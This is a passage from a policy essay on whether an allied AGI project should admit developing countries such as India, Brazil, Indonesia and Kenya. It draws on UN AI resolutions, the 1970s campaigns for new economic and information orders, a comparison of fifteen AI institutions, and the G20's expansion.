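The provisional first track has 16 members, including India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, which all attended the Bletchley summit, are not included. Adan and Belfield are among the memo's 30 authors, though according to the memo, authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation.

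Okolo and Raji, writing in January 2026, reject this kind of inclusion. They want governments to help originate agreements, through rotating leadership and regional working groups with real power to decide, rather than sit on the sidelines of meetings or sign what others have drafted. The second track would let its members take part in discussions but not in governing the most powerful systems.

The memo's criteria would cause trouble for an allied AGI project. China is on the first-track list and New Zealand is not, while Forethought's nine founders include New Zealand but not China or India. An allied project chooses its members partly for trust, so to be honest with India, its founders would have to say that they trusted it less, not that it lacked the capability.

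### Cost, delay, leaks and capacity

The cost of joining is a much bigger obstacle for a project than for a summit. A board seat on Forethought's terms could cost over $10 billion. The founders could charge poorer members less, but if votes depend on how much each member pays, those members would get few votes. The literature on summits offers no solution to this problem, because summits do not need capital.

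Delay is a weaker objection. Adan accepts that large, varied groups take longer to agree and that close allies sometimes need to talk alone. But these points, like Forethought's version of the argument, have little force against admitting only three or four countries.

The usual reply to the fear of leaks is to attach conditions to access. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) proposes "safety assurance", meaning mechanisms that let more countries use AI while addressing the leading states' security concerns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* likewise combines sharing with measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities. Both concern access to AI more than a share in running the project that makes it. A member of an AGI project, however, might learn about unreleased models and their weaknesses. The founders could reduce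 this risk by letting the member vote on deployment without giving it any part of the weights, but it would still need confidential briefings to vote sensibly.

The last objection, that new members would have little to contribute, is unfair to India. Abungu, Malonza and Adan cite a 2023 index that ranked India second for AI talent, and Stanford's 2022 figures, in which Indian developers contributed 24.2 percent of the AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, against 14 percent for Americans. Kenya came last of 62 countries in the 2023 index. These rankings are old, and they measure the ability to build AI, which a board member does not strictly need. A Kenyan minister would not need to know how to train a model to judge whether a deployment would ruin her country's outsourcing firms.

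She would need staff, however. Podar and colleagues list a lack of state capacity among the possible reasons Global South countries have been missing from summits, and an AGI board would have far more technical papers to read. If the developers told her a new model was safe to release, she would need people who could check that claim. Otherwise she would have to take the developers' word for it when she voted.

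## The case that admission would be token, and its roots in the 1970s

Sceptics expect most new members to end up where that Kenyan minister does, voting on models that only the developers understand. They argue that the founders decide what the project is for, who owns it and which questions go to a vote before they invite Brazil or Kenya. The newcomers can then vote only on what is left, while the founders can point to them when somebody calls the project a rich countries' club. A newcomer that objects is free to leave, but its departure would do little more than embarrass the founders, who already have the chips, the money and the engineers.

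The groups that make this argument are mostly talking about AI companies and summits, so applying it to an AGI project is an inference.

### The joint statement of July 2026

Two networks of campaign groups from developing countries wrote the bluntest recent version of the argument that admission would be token. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) puts the Forum at 45 organisations and the Alliance at 26. The networks issued their statement on 3 July, three days before the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). CIPESA (2026), a Ugandan policy group that belongs to the Alliance, published the full text.

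The two networks declared that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". They wrote that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and that communities in the South supply the minerals, land, energy, water and badly paid labour behind the models but have no power over the result. In Buchanan and Keohane's terms this is a claim about normative legitimacy, so it would still stand if Kenya signed a treaty.

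A board seat would not meet most of their demands either. They want rich countries to pay for AI infrastructure and models that people in the South run themselves, on the principle, borrowed from climate policy, that states have different responsibilities. They want a binding treaty on multinational companies, a moratorium on systems such as remote biometric recognition and social scoring, and rules that let communities control the use of their data. They also want a "CERN for AI", meaning a public network of computing centres for researchers from developing countries. Finally, they want AI developers to follow the precautionary principle, which might forbid an AGI project altogether if taken seriously.

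The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) is more practical. The Alliance asks for money so that institutions in developing countries can test AI systems before governments use them in welfare, health or policing. It also asks developers to publish failure rates by language and gender. The Kenyan minister could then ask a testing centre in Nairobi to check the developers' claims.

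Campaign groups do not speak for governments, and the two networks blame Chinese companies as well as American ones, so they have no obvious reason to prefer WAICO to an American project. Lean (2026) was more favourable to China in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, a report for the Malaysia-based Third World Network. Lean contrasted an American policy of deregulating to achieve dominance with a Chinese vision of equal rights and shared benefits, but did not examine how far China's conduct matched that vision.

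Governments have been milder but share the main worry. In the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay's delegation told the Geneva meeting that AI governance could not succeed if "only those who already possess the greatest technological capabilities" shaped it. The South Centre, a policy institute set up by developing countries' governments, went further in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), making an "equal voice" for the Global South a condition of legitimacy. No other country would have an equal voice on a board where the United States held 52 percent of the votes.

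When the Non-Aligned Movement's foreign ministers met in Uganda in October 2025, they did not mention AI in their *Kampala Declaration* (2025). They did want states to make any binding rules on information technology security by consensus within the UN, with equal participation. They also condemned unilateral economic pressure and asked states to stop drawing up unilateral lists of offenders, such as sponsors of terrorism. They would very likely object strongly to Forethought's list of countries in good standing, which is backed by an AI trade ban.

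### The New International Economic Order

Some of this vocabulary dates from the 1970s, when developing countries first demanded a New International Economic Order. In the G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025), foreign ministers still pledged to pursue "a just and equitable international economic order". On APC's website, the Global Digital Justice Forum calls for a just economic order that rests on "digital non-alignment".

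Many of them then lived by exporting raw materials, often through foreign companies that owned the wells and mines. In the winter of 1973–74 the oil exporters roughly quadrupled the price of oil, and for once poor countries seemed able to make rich ones negotiate. Algeria's president, Houari Boumediene, who chaired the Non-Aligned Movement, asked for a special session of the UN General Assembly. On 1 May 1974 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, a declaration on the new order and a programme of action. States would have full sovereignty over their natural resources, including the right to nationalise them. Governments would supervise multinational companies, raw materials would fetch fairer prices, and rich countries would help to transfer technology. But the United States and several of its allies entered reservations, and the American ambassador, John Scali, compared the majority's methods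 to a steamroller.

That December the Assembly did vote, on a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States that Mexico's president, Luis Echeverría, had proposed in 1972. It passed by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain, West Germany, Belgium, Denmark and Luxembourg voted against it, and France, Japan, Italy, Canada and the Netherlands were among those that abstained. The countries that opposed it or abstained owned most of the capital and technology the majority wanted. The main dispute was over nationalisation, because the Charter let a state that seized a foreign company decide the compensation under its own law.

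In 1977 the French jurist René-Jean Dupuy, arbitrating a dispute over Libya's nationalisation of two American oil companies' concessions, had to decide how much legal weight the vote for the Charter carried. He refused to treat its article on nationalisation as binding law because the main industrial countries had not supported it. He relied instead on a 1962 resolution that both rich and poor countries had voted for.

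Technology was harder still, since a government cannot nationalise know-how held in a foreign laboratory. From 1976 the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, worked on a code of conduct for technology transfer. Developing countries wanted binding rules against harsh licences, such as those that stopped a buyer exporting what it made or made it hand its improvements back to the seller. Western governments, whose companies held most of the patents, wanted voluntary guidelines. The two sides also disagreed over whose law should govern a contract. Governments held six negotiating sessions between 1978 and 1985 but never adopted the code.

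By then the wider campaign had collapsed. At a summit in Cancún in October 1981, the leaders of 22 countries discussed opening global negotiations on the whole programme. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher did not want to move economic decisions away from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where countries that contribute more money have more votes, and the negotiations never began. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not service its debts. Over the next few years one developing country after another went to the IMF for a rescue loan, and each negotiated individually as a debtor, no longer as part of a bloc of more than a hundred countries.

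The campaign won a few concessions. Rich countries agreed in 1979 that trade rules would permanently allow lower tariffs on developing countries' goods, and a fund to support commodity producers came into force in 1989, with much less money than its sponsors had wanted. Developing countries made their largest gains outside the UN, by taking over foreign oil companies on their own soil. The companies could threaten to leave, but they could not take the oil with them. Saudi Arabia owned all of Aramco by 1980.

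### The New World Information and Communication Order

The second campaign was about news. Four Western agencies, the Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse, supplied most of the world's foreign news, so a reader in Lagos often got news of Nairobi from an agency in London. More than fifty non-aligned countries took part in a symposium in Tunis on the problem in March 1976. That July, representatives of over sixty countries met in New Delhi and agreed to pool their news agencies.

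They took the campaign to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, where each member has one vote. Its director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, appointed a commission under Seán MacBride, a former Irish foreign minister who had won the Nobel and Lenin peace prizes. Its sixteen members included the novelist Gabriel García Márquez and the American journalist Elie Abel. Their report, *Many Voices, One World* (1980), criticised the concentration of the media in a few countries and companies, and urged developing countries to build their own media. But the commission condemned censorship and would not endorse the licensing of journalists.

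Many Western editors still saw the new order as cover for governments that wanted to control the press. They had some reason to, since the Soviet Union had backed a draft declaration that would have made states responsible for their media, and many of the governments that supported the new order censored newspapers at home. The United States, which had been paying a quarter of UNESCO's budget, gave notice in December 1983 and left a year later, complaining of politicisation, hostility to a free press and free markets, and loose budgeting. Britain left at the end of 1985.

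The majority kept passing texts. In January 1984, weeks after the American notice, non-aligned information ministers met in Jakarta. The conference record, circulated by the United Nations, includes a message from Indira Gandhi, then chair of the movement, arguing that friendship with both blocs demanded a better balanced flow of information. After another non-aligned meeting in September 1985, the General Assembly's resolution *Questions relating to information* cited the economic declaration of 1974 alongside the calls for a new information order. None of this produced satellites or printing presses, and donors gave little money to the programme UNESCO had set up to build media in developing countries. By the end of the decade a new director-general, Federico Mayor, had dropped the campaign. Britain rejoined UNESCO in 1997 and the United States in 2003.

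### Votes for the majority, exits for the owners

In both campaigns, poor countries had the votes to pass almost any text they liked, but rich countries had what the texts called for. A majority could vote for technology transfer but could not make rich countries send the engineers.

This leaves the founders and newcomers of an AGI project with a difficult choice. If India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya had enough votes to defeat the United States on something it cared about, Washington could leave, as it left UNESCO, and take the models with it. If they had too few votes to do that, their seats might change nothing. Forethought's plan falls into the second case because it has an American majority.

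The history also counts against putting the UN in charge, the remedy most sceptics prefer. The two campaigns failed inside universal bodies, where developing countries had equal votes and wrote the agenda. Their failure supports the sceptics' view that votes mean little without control of the technology, but it equally supports Forethought's view that a project with equal votes would lose the United States. Sceptics who favour the UN have to explain why the technology's owners would stay this time. So far the owners seem about as ready to leave as they were in 1983. UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union lead the secretariat of the Global Dialogue, and in July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO again at the end of 2026.

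The comparison with AI fails in at least three ways. One is that developing countries can now turn to China. When the United States left UNESCO, no other member had the money or the technology to replace it, so the Group of 77 had no alternative. A developing country that falls out with an American AGI project can go to Chinese companies, which already offer capable models that anyone may download.

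Developing countries also have less leverage than they did in 1974, when their campaign drew its force from oil, which rich countries had to buy immediately and in huge quantities. The South does contribute to AI, but a few governments could not withhold anything on the joint statement's list (labour, minerals, land, energy and water) with the same effect. Rich countries supply several of these too, and an AI company can move data labelling from Nairobi to Manila much more easily than a refinery could do without crude.

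Finally, an AGI project would be physically located at a few sites, while the new orders were programmes for the whole world's economy and press. The majority in 1974 could not stop a company in Ohio from keeping its patents to itself. Members of an AGI project could in principle hold part of the encrypted weights or host some of the data centres, so that the United States could not leave with everything. The oil nationalisations are a better precedent for this than the Charter. Under Forethought's plan, though, a member such as Brazil or Indonesia would hold no part of the weights. It would be in much the same position as the majority of 1974, but with fewer votes.

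Private ownership complicates admission because companies make many of the main decisions about advanced AI, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* stresses. In 2024 UN members committed to respect human rights in their own digital laws but only "called on" technology companies to respect them. UNCTAD's negotiators had a similar problem with companies that held patents. A project that brought the leading companies under one board would at least remove private ownership as an excuse, because the board's votes could apply to them.

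### Fifteen AI institutions compared

The sceptics' claim that Western founders settle the purpose before they invite anyone else is partly open to measurement. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen international AI bodies and agreements by whom they admit and what they are for. They recorded the entry rule for each, for example whether it was open to every state or only to states with certain values. They also scored how strongly each founding text emphasised a set of principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores into an index:

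orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A separate score from 0 to 2 measured how much weight a body gave to closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Another, from 0 to 5, gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Body or agreement | Entry | Orientation | Development (0–2) | Machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
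| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 AI initiative | Open to all | +1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all | +1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Open to all | 0.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 | 1 | 4 |
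| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0 | 5 |

*Ten of the fifteen cases.*

None of the eight Western-led bodies got the top score for development, and six of them got zero. Six of the other seven got the top score. This fits the sceptics' view, and it would be surprising if an American-led AGI project broke the pattern without outside pressure. Guey and colleagues argue that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine membership open to any state, no test of values and an agenda built around development, which would make it the anchor of a second pole in AI governance.

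That conclusion is less secure than the scores about the Western bodies. The June 2026 draft by Guey and colleagues took WAICO's position from Chinese announcements, a month before governments signed the founding agreement. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They declared no competing interests and published their data, but they had not yet tested whether other coders would give the same scores. Small scoring changes would matter, because UNESCO's recommendation is also open to all and also scores 2 for development, and half a point on one principle would bring it level with China's 2023 initiative. The index is also lopsided, because a text that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1 and appear to lean towards sovereignty and development.

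Guey and colleagues made predictions that make their argument easier to check. They expected that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries missing from the Western bodies, that it would impose no political condition on entry, and that its membership would overlap little with that of the Global Partnership on AI. WAICO's mostly African and Asian membership fits the first prediction, and its open admission fits the second. There is some overlap with the Global Partnership, since Brazil belongs to both. India also belongs to the Global Partnership, so that body's test of shared values has not kept out every large developing country.

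### Open to everyone, with little to share

Defenders of a small project can reasonably reply that a body can admit everyone and still have nothing to give them. The UN's Global Dialogue, for example, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026), but it had no models or data centres to share. Simon Chesterman, who wrote *Architecture Without an Architect?* and was the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that when governments discussed the matter at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, there was no appetite for anything ambitious and very little money.

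Universal membership does not guarantee a hearing either. In April the G77 was already asking for travel support so that developing countries could attend. Afterwards, five civil-society coalitions complained in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that women and Indigenous peoples had been poorly represented and that outside groups had few chances to deal directly with governments. They also asked the organisers to help people from the Global South get visas.

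China backs WAICO and has its own models and chips, so WAICO may have more to share than the UN does. But if China pays for most of it, the other members will depend on China's goodwill, just as sceptics say members of American-led clubs depend on America's.

This reply only partly defends the small project. One percent of a working AGI project could be worth far more to India than an equal vote in an empty organisation, but only if India could rely on getting it. The South Centre told the Geneva meeting that access to AI without the capability to use it was not inclusion, and the same is true of access that the founders can withdraw. If Kenya quarrelled with the founders, it would probably lose its share of the profits and its cheap access to the models, but it would keep the engineers it had trained and the computing centre it owned in Nairobi.

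## What developing countries have asked for at the United Nations

When developing countries' governments speak for themselves, they ask for something close to trained engineers and a local computing centre. They have made these requests mostly at the United Nations, where AI became a regular subject in 2024. Some requests are for a voice in making the rules for AI. Others are for goods, such as computing power, skills, data, money and technology. The distinction matters because the founders of an AGI project could grant either without the other. Granting a voice would help the project earn input legitimacy, while providing goods would help it earn output legitimacy.

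### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. American diplomats worked on the text with more than 120 countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. The draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), lists 55 sponsors, including Brazil and Kenya but not India or Indonesia, and more countries signed up before the adoption. China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), followed on 1 July with American support. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*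 (Lederer, 2024), an Associated Press report, gives the final numbers of sponsors.

| | American-led, March 2024 | Chinese-led, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | 123, including China | More than 140 |
| Voice in governing AI | "Effective, equitable and meaningful participation" in international forums | The same words |
| Part in making AI | Help for developing countries to take part in developing, deploying and using AI | "Equal opportunities" for all states to design, develop and use AI; voluntary joint laboratories |
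| Computing power | Help to harness "data and compute resources" | Infrastructure in general |
| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Money | More funding, no amount | More financing, no amount |
| Human rights | Call to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | General duty of respect |

Both resolutions are non-binding and cover only civilian AI. Each puts its passage on participation in governance in the preamble, where the Assembly gives its reasons, rather than in the numbered paragraphs that ask states to act. The Chinese resolution's reference to "equal opportunities" is also in its preamble. The numbered paragraphs are mostly about goods, and because the terms of a transfer must be mutually agreed, the owner of a technology can refuse to transfer it. In the UNCTAD talks, developing countries had wanted binding rules for such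 deals.

The sponsor lists are better evidence that developing countries accepted the resolutions than that they would have written them the same way. Some of the Chinese wording also served China's interests. The Assembly called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and Fu Cong, China's ambassador, told reporters that American restrictions on investment in Chinese technology did not foster one.

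### The 118 absent countries

Most developing countries had no say in AI initiatives outside the UN. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) counts how many countries had taken part in seven of them: the OECD and G20 AI principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, statements by the Global Partnership on AI and the G7, and the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none. These 118 included 48 of the 54 African countries, 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. One was in eastern Europe, and none were in the UN's group of western states.

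India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya are not among the 118, because all four signed the Bletchley declaration. Admitting them to an AGI project would therefore do nothing directly for the countries with the least voice. If anything, the count understates how many countries are left out, because endorsing a text was enough to count as taking part, so Kenya's signature at Bletchley counted as much as the host's.

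The Advisory Body's experts served in a personal capacity, so its proposals were not government demands. To give more countries a voice, it recommended an international scientific panel and a twice-yearly policy dialogue. To provide practical support, it recommended a capacity development network and a global fund. GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* describes online courses for university students and fellowships in universities and technology companies. The fund would collect public and private donations and spend them in countries with few resources.

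The Body also doubted the premise of an allied AGI project. It called the idea that one state or group of states could control AI an illusion that would fade as the technology spread. That forecast is fair for models that anyone can download but less convincing for a system that costs a trillion dollars to train, which may be why Forethought thinks a brief monopoly is possible.

### The Global Digital Compact

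Governments took up the Body's proposals in September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact as part of the Pact for the Future. The Compact's section on AI (International Telecommunication Union, *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*) committed them to create a scientific panel and start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They agreed to much less on the fund, asking the Secretary-General to propose "innovative voluntary financing options" that would take the Body's idea into account. Financing had come up throughout the negotiations, according to the South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025).

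The governments also encouraged partnerships to give developing countries more access to computing power, open training data and open models, partly so that these countries could train and develop models, not only use them. The governments set no sum for this help, and the Compact left much of the cost to private companies and philanthropists.

### The vote on the Panel's members

The Assembly settled the details on 26 August 2025, again without a vote, in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel would have forty experts, serving for three years in a personal capacity. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus* adds that the appointments had to balance gender and geography, and that the experts would elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Their main task is to assess existing research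 each year. The assessment would help the Kenyan minister understand AI in general, but she would probably learn little from it about unreleased models.

The agreement broke down over the appointments. Reviewers chose the forty from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Panel then chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as its co-chairs.

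The United States, which would lead an allied AGI project, voted against a UN panel that can only write reports. Two years earlier, under a different president, it had sponsored a resolution supporting developing countries' participation in AI governance. A promise to give those countries a voice in an AGI project could be just as fragile if it depended on one American administration.

### New Delhi, February 2026

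India hosted its AI Impact Summit the same month. In *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), the South Centre praised the summit for showing how the concerns of poorer countries could be central to the agenda. It complained that the many AI events of recent years had pushed those concerns aside, and it wanted the results of summits to feed into the UN's new Panel and Dialogue.

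At the opening ceremony of the AI Impact Summit, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). He noted that this was less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue. It is also less than a third of what a single seat on the board would cost under Forethought's plan. Divided equally among the 134 members of the G77, the fund would give each about $22 million, which could train many people but would not pay for a large data centre.

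Guterres announced that governments had responded to his call for a network to exchange help with AI skills and capacity, though he gave no budget for it.

### Geneva, July 2026

Before the first Global Dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This fits what developing countries said in Geneva, but it doesn't prove that they care more about capacity-building than about safety, because the governments came from every region and the submissions were not a survey.

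According to the G77, its delegation asked for permanent support for universities, research centres and regulators, for technology transfer, and for funding for all of these. It argued that the success of the Dialogue would depend on how many more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. This standard judges the Dialogue by its results, but the G77 still claimed a voice in the process. It called the UN the most legitimate and inclusive forum for cooperation on AI and wanted member states at the centre.

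The Panel had just published its preliminary report. The UN's press release led with the report's warning that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities, while the G77 picked out the finding that computing power, models and expertise were concentrated in few hands.

*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an assessment by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, found no mention of human rights in the G77's statement. Japan and Türkiye did not mention them either, while the EU and Australia did. Uruguay, whose delegation had read out the G77's statement, mentioned them when it spoke for itself. The assessment concluded that access to AI technology, together with the ability to govern it, was the one theme that could lead to real commitments. It found little in the statements about a forum that could keep AI development from endangering peace.

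A shortage of trained staff may be one reason for this emphasis. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) called for capacity-building to be the foundation of AI governance, with trained regulators, judges and auditors. They wrote that policymakers in Asia and the Pacific were struggling just to keep up with foreign AI and had hardly begun to discuss catastrophic risks.

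Nearly two years after the Advisory Body proposed the fund, the UN had set a target for it but had not created it. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told reporters in Geneva that the fund would not exist before September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The Panel and the Dialogue, which the Body had proposed at the same time, had both already started work. Governments seem to have found it easier to agree on meetings than on money, particularly as the Dialogue ended in a non-binding co-chairs' summary.

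### New York, September 2026

In the autumn, after several safety breaches at AI companies, 128 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five four years earlier, according to its chair, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), a Reuters report, describes speeches that focused more on power than the G77's had in July. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, told a Security Council session on AI, where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also spoke, that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also objected to their being given standards they had not had an adequate part in shaping.

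John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, warned that bad governance would leave developing countries "dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere". Donald Trump told the Assembly that people were vastly exaggerating the dangers of AI.

India took a somewhat different position, as a supplier of AI tools as well as a country making requests. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, asked Global South countries to make sure that others did not neglect their concerns, and suggested that they share the AI tools they had developed (Outlook India). Finland and Norway, meanwhile, led a call for international control of the most advanced models.

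### Has anyone asked to help build frontier AI?

In the two 2024 resolutions, the Compact's section on AI, and the G77's Geneva statement, governments did not ask for a share in building the most advanced systems, such as shares in a company, votes on training runs or places in a joint AGI project. They came closest in the Chinese-led resolution, which included "equal opportunities" and joint research laboratories, but the laboratories were voluntary and the Assembly wanted the opportunities to respect intellectual property rights. In Geneva the G77 said that the next divide would be over the capacity to "develop", "govern" and "adapt" AI. Read with its list of universities, regulators and public services, this sounds like a request to build useful systems at home rather than to join a race to AGI.

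Some governments might still want a seat, but nobody has offered one. The resolutions cover only civilian AI, so a government interested in AGI for its armed forces had no reason to mention it there. The G77 also negotiates for 134 countries, and it could hardly ask for seats that only India, Brazil and two or three others would get. The UN record contains almost nothing about how any of these governments would respond in private to an American offer.

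If the founders wanted to meet the requests governments have made, funding would be the easier part. A project that spent $1 trillion on one training run could fill the UN's proposed fund for 0.3 percent of that sum. Forethought's plan promises countries in good standing cheap access and a share of the profits, but not the engineers, regulators and computing centres that the G77 asked for in Geneva. At the same meeting, the South Centre warned about dependence on foreign AI, including systems that companies trained on developing countries' own data. Cheap access to a foreign model could deepen that dependence.

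The founders would have to refuse some requests. In the Compact, governments call for wider access to open models, but a project that guards its weights could not openly release its best model. It could perhaps release older or smaller ones, which would meet part of the request without giving away AGI.

The demand for a voice would be harder to satisfy, because building AGI and making rules for it overlap. The board's choice of values for the AI, for example, would affect everyone else, so Wagner's objection to standards made elsewhere applies to that choice even if Congo never wants to train a model. The objection applies much less to the board's choices about chips, contractors and data centre layout, and no government at the UN has asked for a say in those.

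## Whether seats for a few satisfy those left out

If an AGI project admitted India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, 130 of the G77's 134 members would still be outside it. If Congo's foreign minister objected to the project's standards, she might not care much whether a Brazilian had helped to shape them.

The three positions on membership imply different guesses about how those 130 governments would react. Advocates of wider membership would expect them to accept the project more readily, because some members would share their problems and speak up for them. Those who favour a small group would expect outsiders to judge the project by its results, and perhaps to resent any neighbour that got in. Sceptics would expect the newcomers to have too little influence to help anyone, so their presence would not impress outsiders for long.

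The best evidence comes from the G20, which opened a rich countries' club to several developing countries in 2008 and to the African Union in 2023. The UN Security Council is also useful because an attempt to add new permanent members failed there.

### The G20 in November 2008

Until 2008 the leaders of the big economies met as the G8 (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Canada and Russia). They had started a dialogue with Brazil, China, India, Mexico and South Africa, but did not make them members. Finance ministers had met every year since 1999 in a broader forum, the G20. *The G20 and its position within global governance* (Dobson, 2024) traces the G20's membership to "back-of-the-envelope" calculations by Paul Martin of Canada and Lawrence Summers of the United States. They wanted "systemically significant" economies, a term vague enough for them to include Argentina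 and leave out Spain.

When the financial crisis spread in autumn 2008, governments wanted to act together within weeks, but the G8 did not include China, India or Brazil. Nicolas Sarkozy, the French president, would have preferred a small group with shared values, but he pressed George W. Bush for a summit of leaders. Bush invited the whole G20, using the finance ministers' list so that he did not have to draw up a new one. Keith Hennessey, Bush's economic adviser, wrote that officials prepared the summit in 24 days, when one would normally take at least a year. Washington had previously resisted a broader group, according to press reports collected that week in *G20 Economic Summit* (Guebert, 2008). Martin, by then a former prime minister, was delighted that the Americans had realised that emerging economies "have to be at the table".

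The new members gained a good deal. In Pittsburgh in September 2009, the G20 leaders declared the group the "premier forum" for their economic cooperation and agreed to shift some voting power at the IMF towards emerging economies. They had also set up a Financial Stability Board that included major emerging economies, whereas its predecessor had included no developing countries. Brazil had feared that the G20 would undermine the UN, but it later used the group to campaign for IMF reform. China was also wary at first, but later wanted to consolidate the G20's status.

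Some of this came at the expense of outsiders. Several European countries without G20 seats of their own complained that the larger ones had settled the IMF changes with the other G20 members and presented the outcome as already decided.

The rich countries admitted Brazil and India because they could not deal with the crisis alone. The founders of an AGI project would probably need these countries less, and might give them less once they had joined.

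### Norway and the Global Governance Group

In June 2010, Jonas Gahr Støre, then Norway's foreign minister, called the G20 a "self-appointed group" without a mandate and one of the greatest setbacks to international cooperation since the Second World War (*Norway Takes Aim at G-20*, Spiegel Online). He accepted that it might be more representative than the G8 but still considered it arbitrary. He said that South Africa belonged to the G20, but not as a representative of Africa, and that Saudi Arabia did not represent the Arab world. He wanted groups of countries to share seats, as they do at the World Bank.

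Norway had an interest in this remedy, since Støre had proposed in 2009 that the Nordic countries seek a G20 seat. Two months later, Development Today's *Lukewarm on proposal for a Nordic G20 seat* (2009) found no political momentum behind the idea.

Støre is now prime minister, and Norway attended the G20 as a guest in 2024 and 2025. In *The Prime Minister's contribution to the publication* (Norway's Office of the Prime Minister, 2025), he called the G20 a "cornerstone" of global governance, argued that reaching out to other countries strengthened its legitimacy, and wondered whether too many people now sat around the table. Leaders tend to be polite in anniversary volumes, and he still wanted the G20 to respect the UN's special legitimacy. But two years as a guest seem to have softened his criticism more than Brazil's and India's membership had.

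Smaller states complained more gently. In 2009 Singapore organised the Global Governance Group (3G). By March 2010 it had 23 members, including Malaysia, Chile, Jamaica, Rwanda and Senegal, as well as rich countries such as Switzerland. The group's *Strengthening the Framework for G-20 Engagement of Non-Members* (2010) credited the G20 with helping to avert a global depression. The members wanted the G20 to consult all UN members before each summit, let outsiders join working groups on issues that concerned them, and give regional organisations a full and regular part. They did not ask for seats for themselves.

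Countries outside the G20 have gained some access to its summits. *G20 Summit Cracks Open Door to Five Non-Members* (Deen, 2010) reported that South Korea had invited Malawi to the Seoul summit as chair of the African Union, Vietnam as chair of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and Singapore as chair of the Global Governance Group (3G), along with Ethiopia and Spain. The G20 later agreed that each host could invite up to five guests by consensus.

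However, that concession depends on the host. Mereja, an Ethiopian news site, reports in *AU G20 seat* that the United States invited thirteen guests to the Miami summit in December 2026, none of them African.

The 3G's mild tone fits the case for a small founding group, because 3G members praised the G20 for its results even though they did not belong to it. They did not say that India's or Indonesia's membership made the G20 represent them.

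### A seat for fifty-five countries

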